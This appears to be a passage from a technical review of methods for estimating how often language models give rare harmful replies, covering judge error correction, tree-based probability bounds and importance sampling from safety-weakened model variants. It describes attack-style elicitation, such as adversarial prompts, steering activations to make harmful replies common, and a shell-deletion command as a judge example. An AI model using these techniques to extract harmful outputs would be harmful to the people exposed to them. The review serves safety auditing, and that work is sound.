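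How text is split into tokens matters more for word lists. Forbidding the token "the" does not forbid the word, since the model can still build it from smaller tokens. Vieira and colleagues' results imply that only about 38% of complete texts sampled from Llama-3.1-8B use standard splits throughout. A judge that works on the decoded text avoids this problem, because every split of a word decodes to the same string.

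When an auditor does need the probability of a string, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, offer a lower bound that takes little compute. They list the splits that divide just one token of the standard split, add a random selection of others, and sum the model's probabilities for all of them. They compared this sum, leaving out the standard split, with importance sampling from a forbidden-token proposal like that of Boyd and colleagues. With the same number of samples, the importance sampling estimate fell below the lower bound, and so was certainly too low, in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Such proposals therefore underestimate often enough to matter in practice, at least for this kind of query.

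### How a judge's errors distort a low rate

Judging complete replies takes care of the different wordings but brings in the judge's mistakes. Recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation between the measured and the true rate:

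measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 1 reply in 100,000 is harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. In a million replies, it would flag 9 of the 10 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. The measured rate of harm would be about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times too high, and more than 99% of the flagged replies would be harmless. If further training made the model give a tenth as many harmful replies, the number flagged would fall only from about 1,009 to about 1,001.

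Low recall instead makes the measured rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, found that the judge's recall was around 0.2 and concludes that a measured rate of zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate unless human labels are available. If recall is known, the upper limit can be divided by it, so with a recall of 0.2, the limit of 0.003 after 1,000 clean replies rises to 0.015.

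Recent checks of judges have found false-alarm rates far above 1 in 1,000. Huang and colleagues tested judges against the labels of an existing safety dataset. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared a judge with a human annotator on replies from agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts labelled 270 replies. The paper gives error rates of 3.7% and 9.6% as shares of all 270 replies, but its other figures imply that the judge was wrong about roughly 13% of the harmless replies and 13% of the harmful ones.

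| Check | False alarms, % of harmless replies | Misses, % of harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-5 as judge | 41 | 0.4 |
| Huang and colleagues, trained classifier | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, no memory | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 16.5 | 1.1 |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 13 | about 13 |
| *Structured Visual Narratives*, benign prompts | 23 | 42 |

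Some of these disagreements may not be mistakes, because GPT-5 may apply a stricter definition of harm than the people who labelled the dataset. The figures also depend on which replies the judge assesses. The same judge's false-alarm rate nearly quadrupled when the agents had a memory. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector flagged 12% of benign runs but 39% of a harder set of harmless runs. The false-alarm rate on everyday conversations could therefore be much lower than in the table, and an auditor has to measure it on replies like those in the audit.

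Searching for harmful replies makes the problem worse, because the search can favour replies that the judge wrongly flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified samples from tests of attacks on models. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance, and they overestimated how often the attacks succeeded. Judges can also undercount. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), judges looking for replies that followed a state's line gave one to three false alarms in 200 trials but missed many such replies, so the paper treats its rate of 10.9% as a minimum.

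An auditor who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate, a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that this correction removes the bias when the error rates are known, but warns that the estimate will be wrong if those rates come from a sample in which errors are more or less common than in the content being measured. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when recall is not much higher than the false-alarm rate.

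When harmful replies are very rare, correcting for the judge's errors is unreliable even if the judge is excellent. If the auditor in the example put the false-alarm rate at 0.0011 instead of 0.0010, the corrected rate would be negative. At 0.0009, it would be about 12 times the true rate. People would have to label about ten million harmless replies to get the standard error of the false-alarm rate down to the size of the true rate. It would take far less work for them to read the 1,009 flagged replies and find the nine that are harmful. This would remove the false alarms, but the estimate would still be slightly too low because the judge misses some harmful replies.

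### Cheaper stand-ins for the event

Generating and judging thousands of full replies for each prompt is expensive, and the first few tokens already contain some information about what will follow. How much they can tell an auditor depends on both terms in this sum:

P(harm) = Σ P(opening) × P(harm given that opening), over all openings

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time, and 1 in 1,000 of those replies turns harmful later. In the other 1% it opens by agreeing, and a fifth of those replies are harmful. The probability of a harmful reply is then 0.00099 + 0.002, or about 0.003. Using the probability of an agreeing opening, 0.01, as the estimate would overstate the risk about threefold and leave out the third of harmful replies that begin with a refusal.

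The probability of a reply's opening can also be a poor guide to how the reply turns out. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested this on mathematics problems. Gemma4-31B-it gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about 3 in 10 million. It solved nearly as many problems when forced to start with the unlikely tokens. This may not hold for harmful requests, because an opening refusal often determines the rest of the reply.

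**Refusal and agreement openings.** *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's log-probabilities for a few refusal openings, such as "Sorry, I cannot", and agreement openings, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help". The score is the average log-probability per token of the refusal openings minus that of the agreement openings, and a prompt counts as harmful if its score exceeds a threshold. The check adds about 3 to 15 milliseconds when the software reuses its earlier computation on the prompt. Across eight models, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged between 79 and 86 out of 100, and the best result matched dedicated safety classifiers.

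The results depend heavily on the choice of openings. With hand-written openings on Qwen3-8B, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one only 30% of the time, which is worse than chance. With openings found by an automated search, it scored higher 84% of the time. Openings did not transfer well between reasoning models and conversational models.

All these results concern harmful prompts rather than harmful replies, a crucial difference for an audit. A high score means that the model is likely to refuse, so a dangerous request that the model is likely to fulfil gets a low score and looks harmless. *Prefix Probing* is useful for filtering requests, but its score does not estimate the probability of a harmful reply.

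*ProbGuard* predicts how likely a partly written reply is to become harmful. Huang and colleagues sample 16 continuations of the partial reply, label them with a trained classifier, and use the harmful share as the target. They then train a second model to predict that share from the prompt and the 50 most probable tokens at each step so far. This model needs only about ten steps of output instead of a set of full replies. An auditor could estimate the risk of a prompt by averaging the predictions over many sampled openings.

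On one dataset, *ProbGuard*'s predictions for Qwen3-8B had a mean squared error of 0.014, compared with 0.115 for the best earlier method. This supports *ProbGuard* as a predictor of its own classifier's verdicts, since that classifier supplied the targets for both training and testing. It is little evidence about rare harm, because with 16 continuations the smallest target above zero is 6.25%, and a state with a 1% risk gets a target of zero 85% of the time. In one set of tests, *ProbGuard* also cut the average success rate of six attacks on Qwen3-8B from 54% to under 1%, but the tests used only harmful prompts, so they did not measure how often it would stop harmless replies. Its release page recommends validating it on the kind of material it will be used on.

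In multiple-choice tests, examiners often take the answer letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's choice. This takes one prediction and needs no judge. Wang and colleagues compared this letter with the answers that six chat models wrote to 414 opinion questions. With the least restrictive instructions, the two disagreed in 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13% for the largest. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but not all. On a knowledge test, the smallest model refused every question about moral scenarios, although one letter still had the highest probability. When the prompt contained a sample answer of "C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was "C" about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

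*Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up, found that the written answers also changed less than the letters did when the prompt was altered. The two methods were similarly stable only for the one model where they agreed. These models are old, and the mismatch was smaller in larger models, so the problem may be smaller today. An auditor who wants to use the letter can generate full answers to a sample of the questions and measure how often they disagree with it.

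## Bounds from a partial tree of continuations

An auditor with a judge can also work without random sampling. The possible continuations of a prompt form a tree that starts at the prompt, and each branch adds one token. A single prediction gives the probabilities of all the branches that leave a partial reply, and the chain rule combines these into the probability of each path. The whole tree is too large to build, but any part of it puts limits on the probability of harm. For a given model and judge, these limits are certain to hold, whereas a Clopper-Pearson interval can miss the true rate if the sample is unlucky.

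### Found, cleared and unexplored probability

At any point in the search, the total probability of one divides into the mass F of branches found to be harmful, the mass C of branches cleared as harmless, and the mass U of branches still unexplored. The unexplored branches could all turn out harmless or all harmful, so

F ≤ P(harm) ≤ F + U

Boyd and colleagues' beam search also adds up the probabilities of the continuations it finds. The upper bound here comes from tracking everything the search has left out.

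Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, work through a small example. A user asks for a command that lists files, and the judge rejects any reply that contains a command for deleting files or changing permissions, or the path of the password file. After eight predictions the tree looks like this:

| Reply | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | cleared |
| `ls` | 0.18 | cleared |
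| `echo ~` | 0.10 | cleared |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | found harmful |
| eight other branches, none above 0.06 | 0.33 | unexplored |

The probability of a harmful reply is therefore between 0.09 and 0.42. The judge could have rejected `rm` (0.12) and `chmod` (0.05) as soon as they appeared, since no later token can remove them from the reply. That would have raised the lower limit to 0.17 and avoided three predictions.

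This shortcut relies on the closure condition of Nazeri and colleagues, which requires that a harmful reply stay harmful whatever follows. A word list always meets this condition, but a judge that scores the whole reply may not, because text that begins like instructions can end as a warning. In a test on toxic language, Wadhwa and colleagues count a reply as toxic if any opening part reaches the classifier's threshold. This makes the condition true by definition, but slightly changes the event being measured.

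### LLMChecker

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes LLMChecker, a program that builds the tree. At each partial reply, it keeps the most likely next tokens until their total probability reaches α, up to a maximum of k tokens. It sends the rest to an end state, which later work calls "unknown". It does not rescale the probabilities of the kept tokens, so every path keeps the probability that the model gives it.

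A scoring function then attaches a number to each text, such as a count of male and female terms. To find the probability of reaching a property, a model checker (software that computes exact probabilities for systems that move randomly between states) works backwards through the tree. A text with the property gets the value 1, any other end of the tree gets 0, and every earlier text s gets

V(s) = Σ p(t | s) × V(s followed by t), over the kept tokens t

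The value at the prompt is the found mass F.

Gross and colleagues gave two Gemma models the opening words of a well-known novel. The found probability that the next five tokens would closely match the original was 0.33 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.06 for the 2-billion-parameter one. They also searched for gendered terms in the five tokens after "The player won because". For Mistral-7B, the found probability was 0.037 for male terms and 0.003 for female terms, and they conclude that the model leans towards male terms. But this test used an α of 0.8, which guarantees coverage of only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the probability, and less wherever the cap of 15 tokens applied. The unexplored part could be large enough to reverse the result. Even with this limited coverage, the query for male terms needed a tree of 255,085 states and about 13 hours of computation.

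The same group later stated the two bounds as a theorem in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026). They also warn, importantly for safety work, that finding no violation in the kept part of the tree does not show that there are none. They tested small specialised models, including one that plans manufacturing steps with a vocabulary of 53 tokens. One version answered every test item correctly with greedy decoding, yet 9% of its probability lay in branches that the tree had dropped. For the best-trained version, about 1.9% remained unexplored even when the program kept every token with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, because the remaining probability was spread thinly over many continuations.

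An auditor can narrow the interval by reopening the dropped branches with the most probability. Five rounds cut the median unexplored probability from 0.048 to 0.035 for a moderately trained version, but only from 0.93 to 0.92 for the weakest version.

### Harmful probability behind a refusal

In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) applied the LLMChecker rule to harmful requests and called the method bounded continuation analysis. They tested four open models on 100 requests from a public benchmark. Each tree was eight tokens deep, with α = 0.99 and k = 2, so it had at most 256 ends. A language model judged the text at each end.

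| Model | Harmful greedy replies | Harmful mass found | Rank correlation with sampled harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.53 |

With greedy decoding, the four models look equally safe. The trees show a hundredfold difference between Mistral and Llama.

The correlations come from a separate check on 540 altered versions of 30 of the requests. Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each version, labelled them with a different classifier, and compared the ranking of the harm rates with the ranking of the found masses. The agreement is good enough to help an auditor decide which prompts to examine first. But rank correlation doesn't measure how close the found masses are to the true rates, and it would be perfect even if every found mass were a tenth of the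 true rate. The check also didn't cover the plain requests, on which three of the four models had very little harmful mass to rank.

If the kept tokens hold at least 99% of the probability at each of eight steps, the tree covers at least 0.99⁸, or 92%. But the trees keep at most two tokens per step, so this requires the two most likely tokens to hold 99% between them every time. If they hold 80% at each step, the tree covers only 0.8⁸, or 17%. Even one step at 80%, with the other seven at 99%, lowers the guarantee to 75%. The two-token limit probably often keeps coverage below 99% per step, since Gross and colleagues found that the Gemma models needed three tokens, on average, to pass even 90%.

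Kapoor and colleagues state that the guarantee fails when the cap binds, but they report only the probability mass they found, not the mass left unexplored. The 0.211 for Mistral is large enough to matter whatever the tree left out. The 0.002 for Llama could mean that the model rarely complies, or that the tree left out most of the replies in which it complies. Strictly, the figures do not show which model is safer.

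A judge can also tell only so much from eight tokens, which is about six words of English. "Sure, here is a guide to" contains no instructions. A judge that labels it harmful is predicting the rest of the reply, and the model may still refuse or write something useless. The closure condition then fails, and the found mass is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful full reply. It is closer to the probability that the reply opens by agreeing, which misses harm that follows a refusal. The correlations with sampled replies are the best evidence that these short texts are informative at all.

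### How much of the tree an auditor can explore

Wadhwa and colleagues always expand the most likely unexplored partial reply. They prove that no other order needs fewer predictions to bring every remaining partial reply below a chosen probability ε. The number of predictions can still be large, because there may be many partial replies with small probabilities.

The tests covered five open models with up to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per task. Each prompt had added instructions that push the model towards a bad answer. The table gives the average bounds on the probability of a toxic reply of up to 32 tokens.

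| Model | At least | At most | Unexplored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.22 |

Intervals this wide can still show which of two models is less toxic. On these prompts, both Qwen3 models are less toxic on average than the other three, because their upper limits lie below the others' lower limits. The intervals don't show which of the two Qwen3 models is less toxic.

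Narrowing the bounds further takes many more predictions. For Qwen3-4B, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 took about 50 times as many predictions and reduced the average unexplored mass only from 0.27 to 0.18. But in a privacy test where the model had to complete an email address in at most 16 tokens, 15 to 26 predictions per prompt left no more than 0.04 unexplored on average, because only a few answers were at all likely.

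This method handles refusals poorly because a model can word them in so many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues also examined reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In 301 samples of the toxicity test, one model's working ended in a decision to refuse. The program certified only one of the answers that followed as at least 90% likely to be harmless, and nine as more than 10% likely to be toxic. It could not classify the other 291, largely because each wording of a refusal was too improbable for the search to reach.

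A useful lower bound is much easier to get for a text that the model has memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that a model reproduces a passage from its training data with a few tokens changed. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 7B, the bound was about 0.01, or 89% of the estimate from 10,000 sampled continuations, and it took about as much computation as 20 samples. The matching continuations were all close to a single known text, which is seldom true of harmful answers. The bound can also be zero if the search drops every matching continuation.

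### Guided search and temperature

If harm is rare, a search that starts with the most likely replies mostly explores refusals. Nazeri and colleagues steer the search towards harmful replies. They take 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt, sampled from a model without restrictions, and average the target model's internal activations over each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with harmful text. They then score each partial reply by multiplying its probability by a measure of how far its activations point in that direction, with a bonus for short texts.

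The program expands the partial reply with the highest score and passes each new branch to the judge. If the judge finds a branch harmful, the program adds its probability to the total and stops searching below it. This uses half of the budget. The program uses the other half to extend the most promising partial replies, adding the likeliest token each time, until they turn harmful or reach the length limit. A poor guide can make the bound small, but the bound remains valid because it counts only branches that the judge found harmful.

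The table shows the lower bounds from three tests on dangerous requests. Each test used a word list as the judge, a limit of 128 tokens per reply, the ten most likely tokens at each step and a budget of 1,000 tokens. Naive sampling with the same budget found no harmful replies in these tests, and the last row gives its 95% upper limits.

| Temperature | Phi-4 | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
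| 0.2 | 0 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 0.4 | 4 × 10⁻³⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.6 | 8 × 10⁻²³ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.8 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 1.0 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Upper limit from sampling | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.06 to 0.09 |

The upper limit for Phi-4 reached 0.28 with the twenty most likely tokens instead of ten. These limits are high mainly because the budget was only 1,000 tokens, which is enough for few more than 12 replies. Even if all 12 replies are clean, the upper limit is 0.26.

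Temperature has a strong effect because dividing the scores by τ raises the ratio between any two token probabilities to the power 1/τ. A token that is 100 times less likely than another at temperature 1 is 100⁵, or ten billion, times less likely at 0.2. If a harmful reply needs several such tokens, these reductions multiply. A bound computed at one temperature therefore does not apply at another.

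The bounds do not always rise with temperature, though. For Llama-3.1-8B, the bound fell about 300-fold between temperatures 0.8 and 1.0. At temperature 1.0, allowing twenty tokens per step instead of ten raised it from 10⁻¹⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷. Changes this large probably reflect which branches the search happened to reach more than the model's behaviour.

In two further tests, the bound was far below the true rate of harm. At the higher temperatures, naive sampling found harm in 2% to 10% of the replies. Nazeri and colleagues give tree bounds for some of these settings, and they are between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶, at least three million times smaller than the sampled rate. A tiny lower bound is therefore not evidence of a tiny risk, and an auditor should try naive sampling before a guided search.

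Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of the guided search and compared it with their likeliest-first search on 50 of the toxicity prompts. For Gemma-3-12B, the average lower bound on harm was 0.34 with the guided search and 0.70 with likeliest-first. Toxic replies were common in that test, so it doesn't show which search is better when harm is rare.

### Truncated and full samplers

A lower bound for one sampler may be false for another. If the tree uses the model's own probabilities without rescaling, as in LLMChecker and bounded continuation analysis, the total probability of the harmful paths found is a lower bound for sampling without truncation. It is also a lower bound for truncated sampling at the same temperature if the truncation keeps every token on those paths, because rescaling can only raise the probabilities of the tokens that are kept.

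If the tree uses rescaled probabilities, the probability of harm found in it can exceed the full sampler's true probability of harm. For example, if the ten most likely tokens hold 90% of the probability at each step, keeping only those tokens and rescaling multiplies the probability of a 20-token path by about 8 and that of a 128-token path by about 700,000. Cooper and colleagues rescale after keeping 40 tokens and state that their bound applies to that sampler.

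It is less clear whether Nazeri and colleagues use the full distribution or a truncated one. They define harm under the model's own distribution and describe the number of tokens per step as a limit on the search. But their pseudocode uses both a temperature and that number to get the model's probabilities, then expands every token with a probability above zero, which suggests a truncated distribution. Under either reading, the bounds hold for a sampler that keeps the same ten or twenty tokens. If the probabilities were rescaled, the bounds may not hold for a sampler that draws from the full distribution.

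Auditing the truncated sampler directly can also make the interval much narrower, since there are fewer continuations to explore. When Wadhwa and colleagues reran the toxicity test on Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.7, with top-p at 0.8 and top-k at 20, the average unexplored mass fell from 0.22 to 0.04, and the test used a little over half as many predictions as before.

### What a wide interval supports

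An interval from 4 × 10⁻³⁴ to 0.26 is consistent with a model that will never give the harmful reply in practice and with one that gives it about a quarter of the time. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful replies they found that the model cannot be certified as safe. That follows only if "safe" means a probability of exactly zero, which no model can meet under full sampling because every token has a nonzero probability. An auditor could get a positive lower bound for any model by writing a harmful reply by hand and scoring it. A positive bound means more under truncation, because every token of the reply was among the model's most likely at its step.

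Whether the bound matters depends on its size. At 6 × 10⁻⁷, a million people sending the same prompt would receive at least 0.6 harmful replies on average, which a developer might well want to know. At 4 × 10⁻³⁴, even with the largest realistic number of users, none would ever see one.

For a rare harm, a useful upper bound has to come from sampling. To show with a tree that the probability of harm is below 1 in 10,000, an auditor would have to find harmless continuations that together hold more than 99.99% of the probability. None of the toxicity tests above came close to that. With sampling, the auditor can make the same claim with 95% confidence if about 30,000 replies are all harmless. An auditor can also take the lower bound from the tree and the upper bound from the sample, but the gap between them may still be wide. In the Llama-3.2-3B test at temperature 0.8, 10,000 harmless replies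 would give an upper bound of 0.0003, about 500 times the lower bound.

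## Estimating rare replies by sampling from an altered model

An auditor can often estimate how often a model gives a rare harmful reply from far fewer samples by drawing them from an altered version of the model. Weakening the model's safety training makes harmful replies common, and the auditor can then use importance sampling to convert their frequency in the altered model into the much lower rate in the original.

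### Replies from a less safe variant

With the variant as the proposal, each harmful reply counts for its weight p(y)/q(y), also called its likelihood ratio. Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies from the variant are harmful, and the target is 2,000 times less likely than the variant to write each of them. The target's estimated rate of harmful replies is 200 × (1/2,000) / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Naive sampling would need about two million replies to produce 200 harmful ones.

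The method works best when the variant's harmful replies resemble those the target would write. A variant of the same network is a natural choice because it keeps most of the target's knowledge and phrasing. An unrelated model might comply just as often, but the target would give many of that model's wordings tiny probabilities, and the ratios would vary enormously. The auditor also needs token probabilities from both models, because the target has to score every reply the variant writes.

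One can make a variant by changing the model's internal activations while it writes, training it further, or giving it a different prompt. Angell and colleagues change the activations and can adjust how strongly they do so. A stronger change produces more harmful replies but also moves the variant further from the target, which makes the ratios vary more. Mixing and switching bring the variant closer to the target again.

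Mixing blends the two models' probabilities at every token:

q_mix(token) = (1 − α) × q(token) + α × p(token)

This keeps the ratio for any single token at or below 1/α. With α = 0.5, the limit is 2 for one token but 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, for a reply of 100 tokens. Mixing therefore keeps the weights finite, but they can still be huge.

With switching, the variant writes the first few tokens and the target writes the rest. Every ratio after the switch is 1, so the weight of a 300-token reply might depend on only the first ten tokens. This suits requests where the opening determines whether the model complies. Some replies may open with a refusal and then turn harmful, and switching does little to make those more common in the sample.

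Angell and colleagues choose the strength, the mixing share and the switching point by first drawing pilot replies with many random combinations of the three. They then pick the combination that gives the most probability to the harmful pilot replies, after weighting each reply by its likelihood ratio. This procedure, called the cross-entropy method, can score a new combination without generating more replies. They ran the search on 10% of the requests and used one combination for all requests. In a test with 500 draws per request, this choice had the smallest error for every target model they tested. But the search uses only the pilot replies, so a kind of failure that never appears among them cannot influence the choice.

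### How well the estimates matched brute force

In the repeated-sampling test on 313 harmful requests, the ranking of the models depended on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did when each request was sampled only a few times, but to more requests beyond about 1,000 samples each.

Angell and colleagues compared 1,000 weighted replies from the variant with a reference set of 10,000 replies from each of the five target models. Most estimates agreed closely. Overall, importance sampling matched the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

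They also tested harmless but leading questions, 20 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 for hallucination (inventing facts). On two models, importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size. The gain was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

The evidence is much weaker for very low rates. The comparison left out every request for which the reference samples contained no harmful reply. If these were the same samples as in the repeated-sampling test, this removed 26% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B, 73% for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. Even a measured rate of 1 in 10,000 is based on only one harmful reply, and its 95% interval runs from 0.0000025 to 0.00056. An estimate could be several times too high or too low and still fall within that interval.

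Leaving out the zeros can also make a correct estimate look wrong. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply in the reference sample. If it does, the reference rate is at least 1 in 10,000, or ten times the true rate.

Some published estimates are far too small to check against the reference. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful reply at 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama-3.1-8B and zero for Qwen2.5-7B. The zero most likely means that the sample contained no harmful replies. The Phi-4 estimate could come from a few harmful replies with tiny weights, while the sample missed the replies that account for most of the probability of harm.

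Weighting can magnify the judge's mistakes. If the target refuses 99.9% of the time and the variant refuses 20% of the time, a refusal from the variant has an average weight of about 5. In a sample of 1,000, one refusal that the judge wrongly flags adds about 0.005 to the estimate, which is 50 times a true rate of 1 in 10,000. Reading the flagged replies with the largest weights would catch such errors with little work.

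### Why long replies need more samples

The weight of a reply is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences build up. Consider two replies of 100 tokens each. If the variant makes every token in one reply 5% more likely than the target does, and every token in the other 5% less likely, the two weights differ by a factor of about 22,000. For a reasoning model, the product also includes the reasoning tokens before the answer, which can far outnumber those in the answer.

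*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) studies an example with coin flips. The coin of interest lands heads 70% of the time, but each draw is 100 flips of a fair coin. The average weight should be 1, while a typical draw has 50 heads and a weight of only 0.00016. More than half of the average comes from sequences with at least 70 heads, which a fair coin produces about once in 25,000 draws. With 1,000 draws, there is a 96% chance of seeing none of these sequences, and the estimate will usually be far too low.

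They show that, for a rare event, the number of draws needed is roughly exp(D), where D measures how far the proposal is from the target's own harmful replies:

D = Σ P(y | harm) × ln[P(y | harm) / q(y)], over all harmful replies y

Here P(y | harm) is the probability of reply y among the target's harmful replies. For the ideal proposal, D is zero and one draw is enough. For naive sampling, exp(D) equals 1/P(harm), the expected number of draws per harmful reply. The rule is approximate because the number of draws needed also depends on how much the log weights vary. In the coin example, exp(D) is about 3,700, but a typical variation in the log weight changes the weight by a factor of nearly 50.

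Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give an exact condition for the estimate to become reliable. The number of draws must be much larger than a reply's weight divided by P(harm), for nearly all harmful replies that the target itself writes. An auditor usually can't check this, because doing so requires harmful replies from the target, which the sample was meant to replace.

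The sample can also look reliable when it isn't. In the coin example, Chatterjee and Diaconis computed the standard error from the draws, as most researchers would, and it stayed fairly small up to a million draws even though the estimate had not converged. They propose checking what share of the total weight comes from the largest single draw, and treating a large share as a warning. But they also construct a case where this check fails. Suppose a million replies are equally likely under the proposal, and one of them has half of the target's probability. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss that reply. All the weights in the sample will then be equal, so the check will give no warning, but the estimate will be half the true value.

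### Failures that the variant does not share

An altered model may fail in different ways from the target. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot insults the user, and the only possible insults are X and Y. The altered model insults the user half the time and in practice always uses X.

| Insult | Probability in target | Probability in variant | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.000002 |
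| Y | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 draws from the variant, about 500 contain X and almost certainly none contain Y. The estimate is 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or 1 in a million, but the true rate is 11 in a million. All the insults in the sample have the same weight, so the result appears very precise.

The estimator is still right on average, but only because of extremely rare samples. About one sample in 100,000 includes Y, and that sample gives an estimate of about 1, which would mean that the target insults every user. If the variant could never write Y, even the average would be wrong.

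Under Beh and colleagues' condition, the auditor would need far more than 91 million draws from this variant to get a reliable estimate. The corresponding figure for naive sampling is 91,000. The variant therefore requires about 1,000 times as many draws as naive sampling, even though half of its replies are insults. A high rate of harmful replies is not enough to show that a variant is a good proposal.

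One safeguard is to draw half the replies from the target and half from the variant, and to divide p(y) by the average of the two probabilities. No reply can then have a weight above 2, however long it is. For the insults, the figure falls from 91 million to about 180,000, twice the figure for naive sampling. If the two models are mixed at every token instead, the limit grows with the length of the reply.

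An importance sampling estimate is also better evidence that a risk is high than that it is low. The weights cannot be negative and the estimate is right on average, so it exceeds 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower limit. No similar rule gives an upper limit, because the sample contains no information about a failure that the variant almost never produces.

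### A proposal trained for each event

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that the method of Angell and colleagues needs examples of the event to build and tune the variant, and these may be hard to find. They instead train the proposal with a smoother signal that can guide it before the event has ever occurred. They also penalize it for moving too far from the target at each token. During training, the program adjusts this penalty according to the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weight is spread over the draws. As the insult example shows, the proposal can miss some failures even when the weights are evenly spread.

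Tests of the method covered more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Each event had an independently estimated reference probability. For events defined by the presence of certain tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, even with training included.

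The estimates are still rough at these rates. With 128 draws per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ fell within a factor of about 16 of the reference, on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. But the models are small, and the events are much simpler than harmful advice because they had to be easy to verify. The results show that importance sampling can work far below 1 in 10,000, but not that existing estimates of harm at those levels are correct.

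### Extrapolating from blended models

Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, uses a less safe variant of the target model but doesn't need likelihood ratios. It takes a weighted average of the scores that the two models give each token, with weight a on the target and 1 − a on the variant. Harmful replies are common when a is near 0 and rare when it is near 1. The auditor measures the rate of harmful replies at several values of a, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to a = 1, which is the unaltered target.

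For example, if the rate is 10% at a = 0.4 and 1% at a = 0.6, it falls tenfold for every 0.2, and the line reaches 1 in 10,000 at a = 1. Extending the line magnifies small errors. If the measured rate at 0.6 were 1.5% instead of 1%, the estimate at a = 1 would be 3.4 times higher. With 100 replies per blend, the auditor can barely measure rates below 1%, so estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires extending the line across three more powers of ten.

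The test used 200 harmful requests and Qwen 3 4B, with 100,000 replies to each request as the reference. Among requests that received no harmful reply in 100 attempts, it measured how well the estimates separated those with at least one harmful reply in 100,000 from those with none. Extrapolation did this as well as naive sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it also did better than importance sampling.

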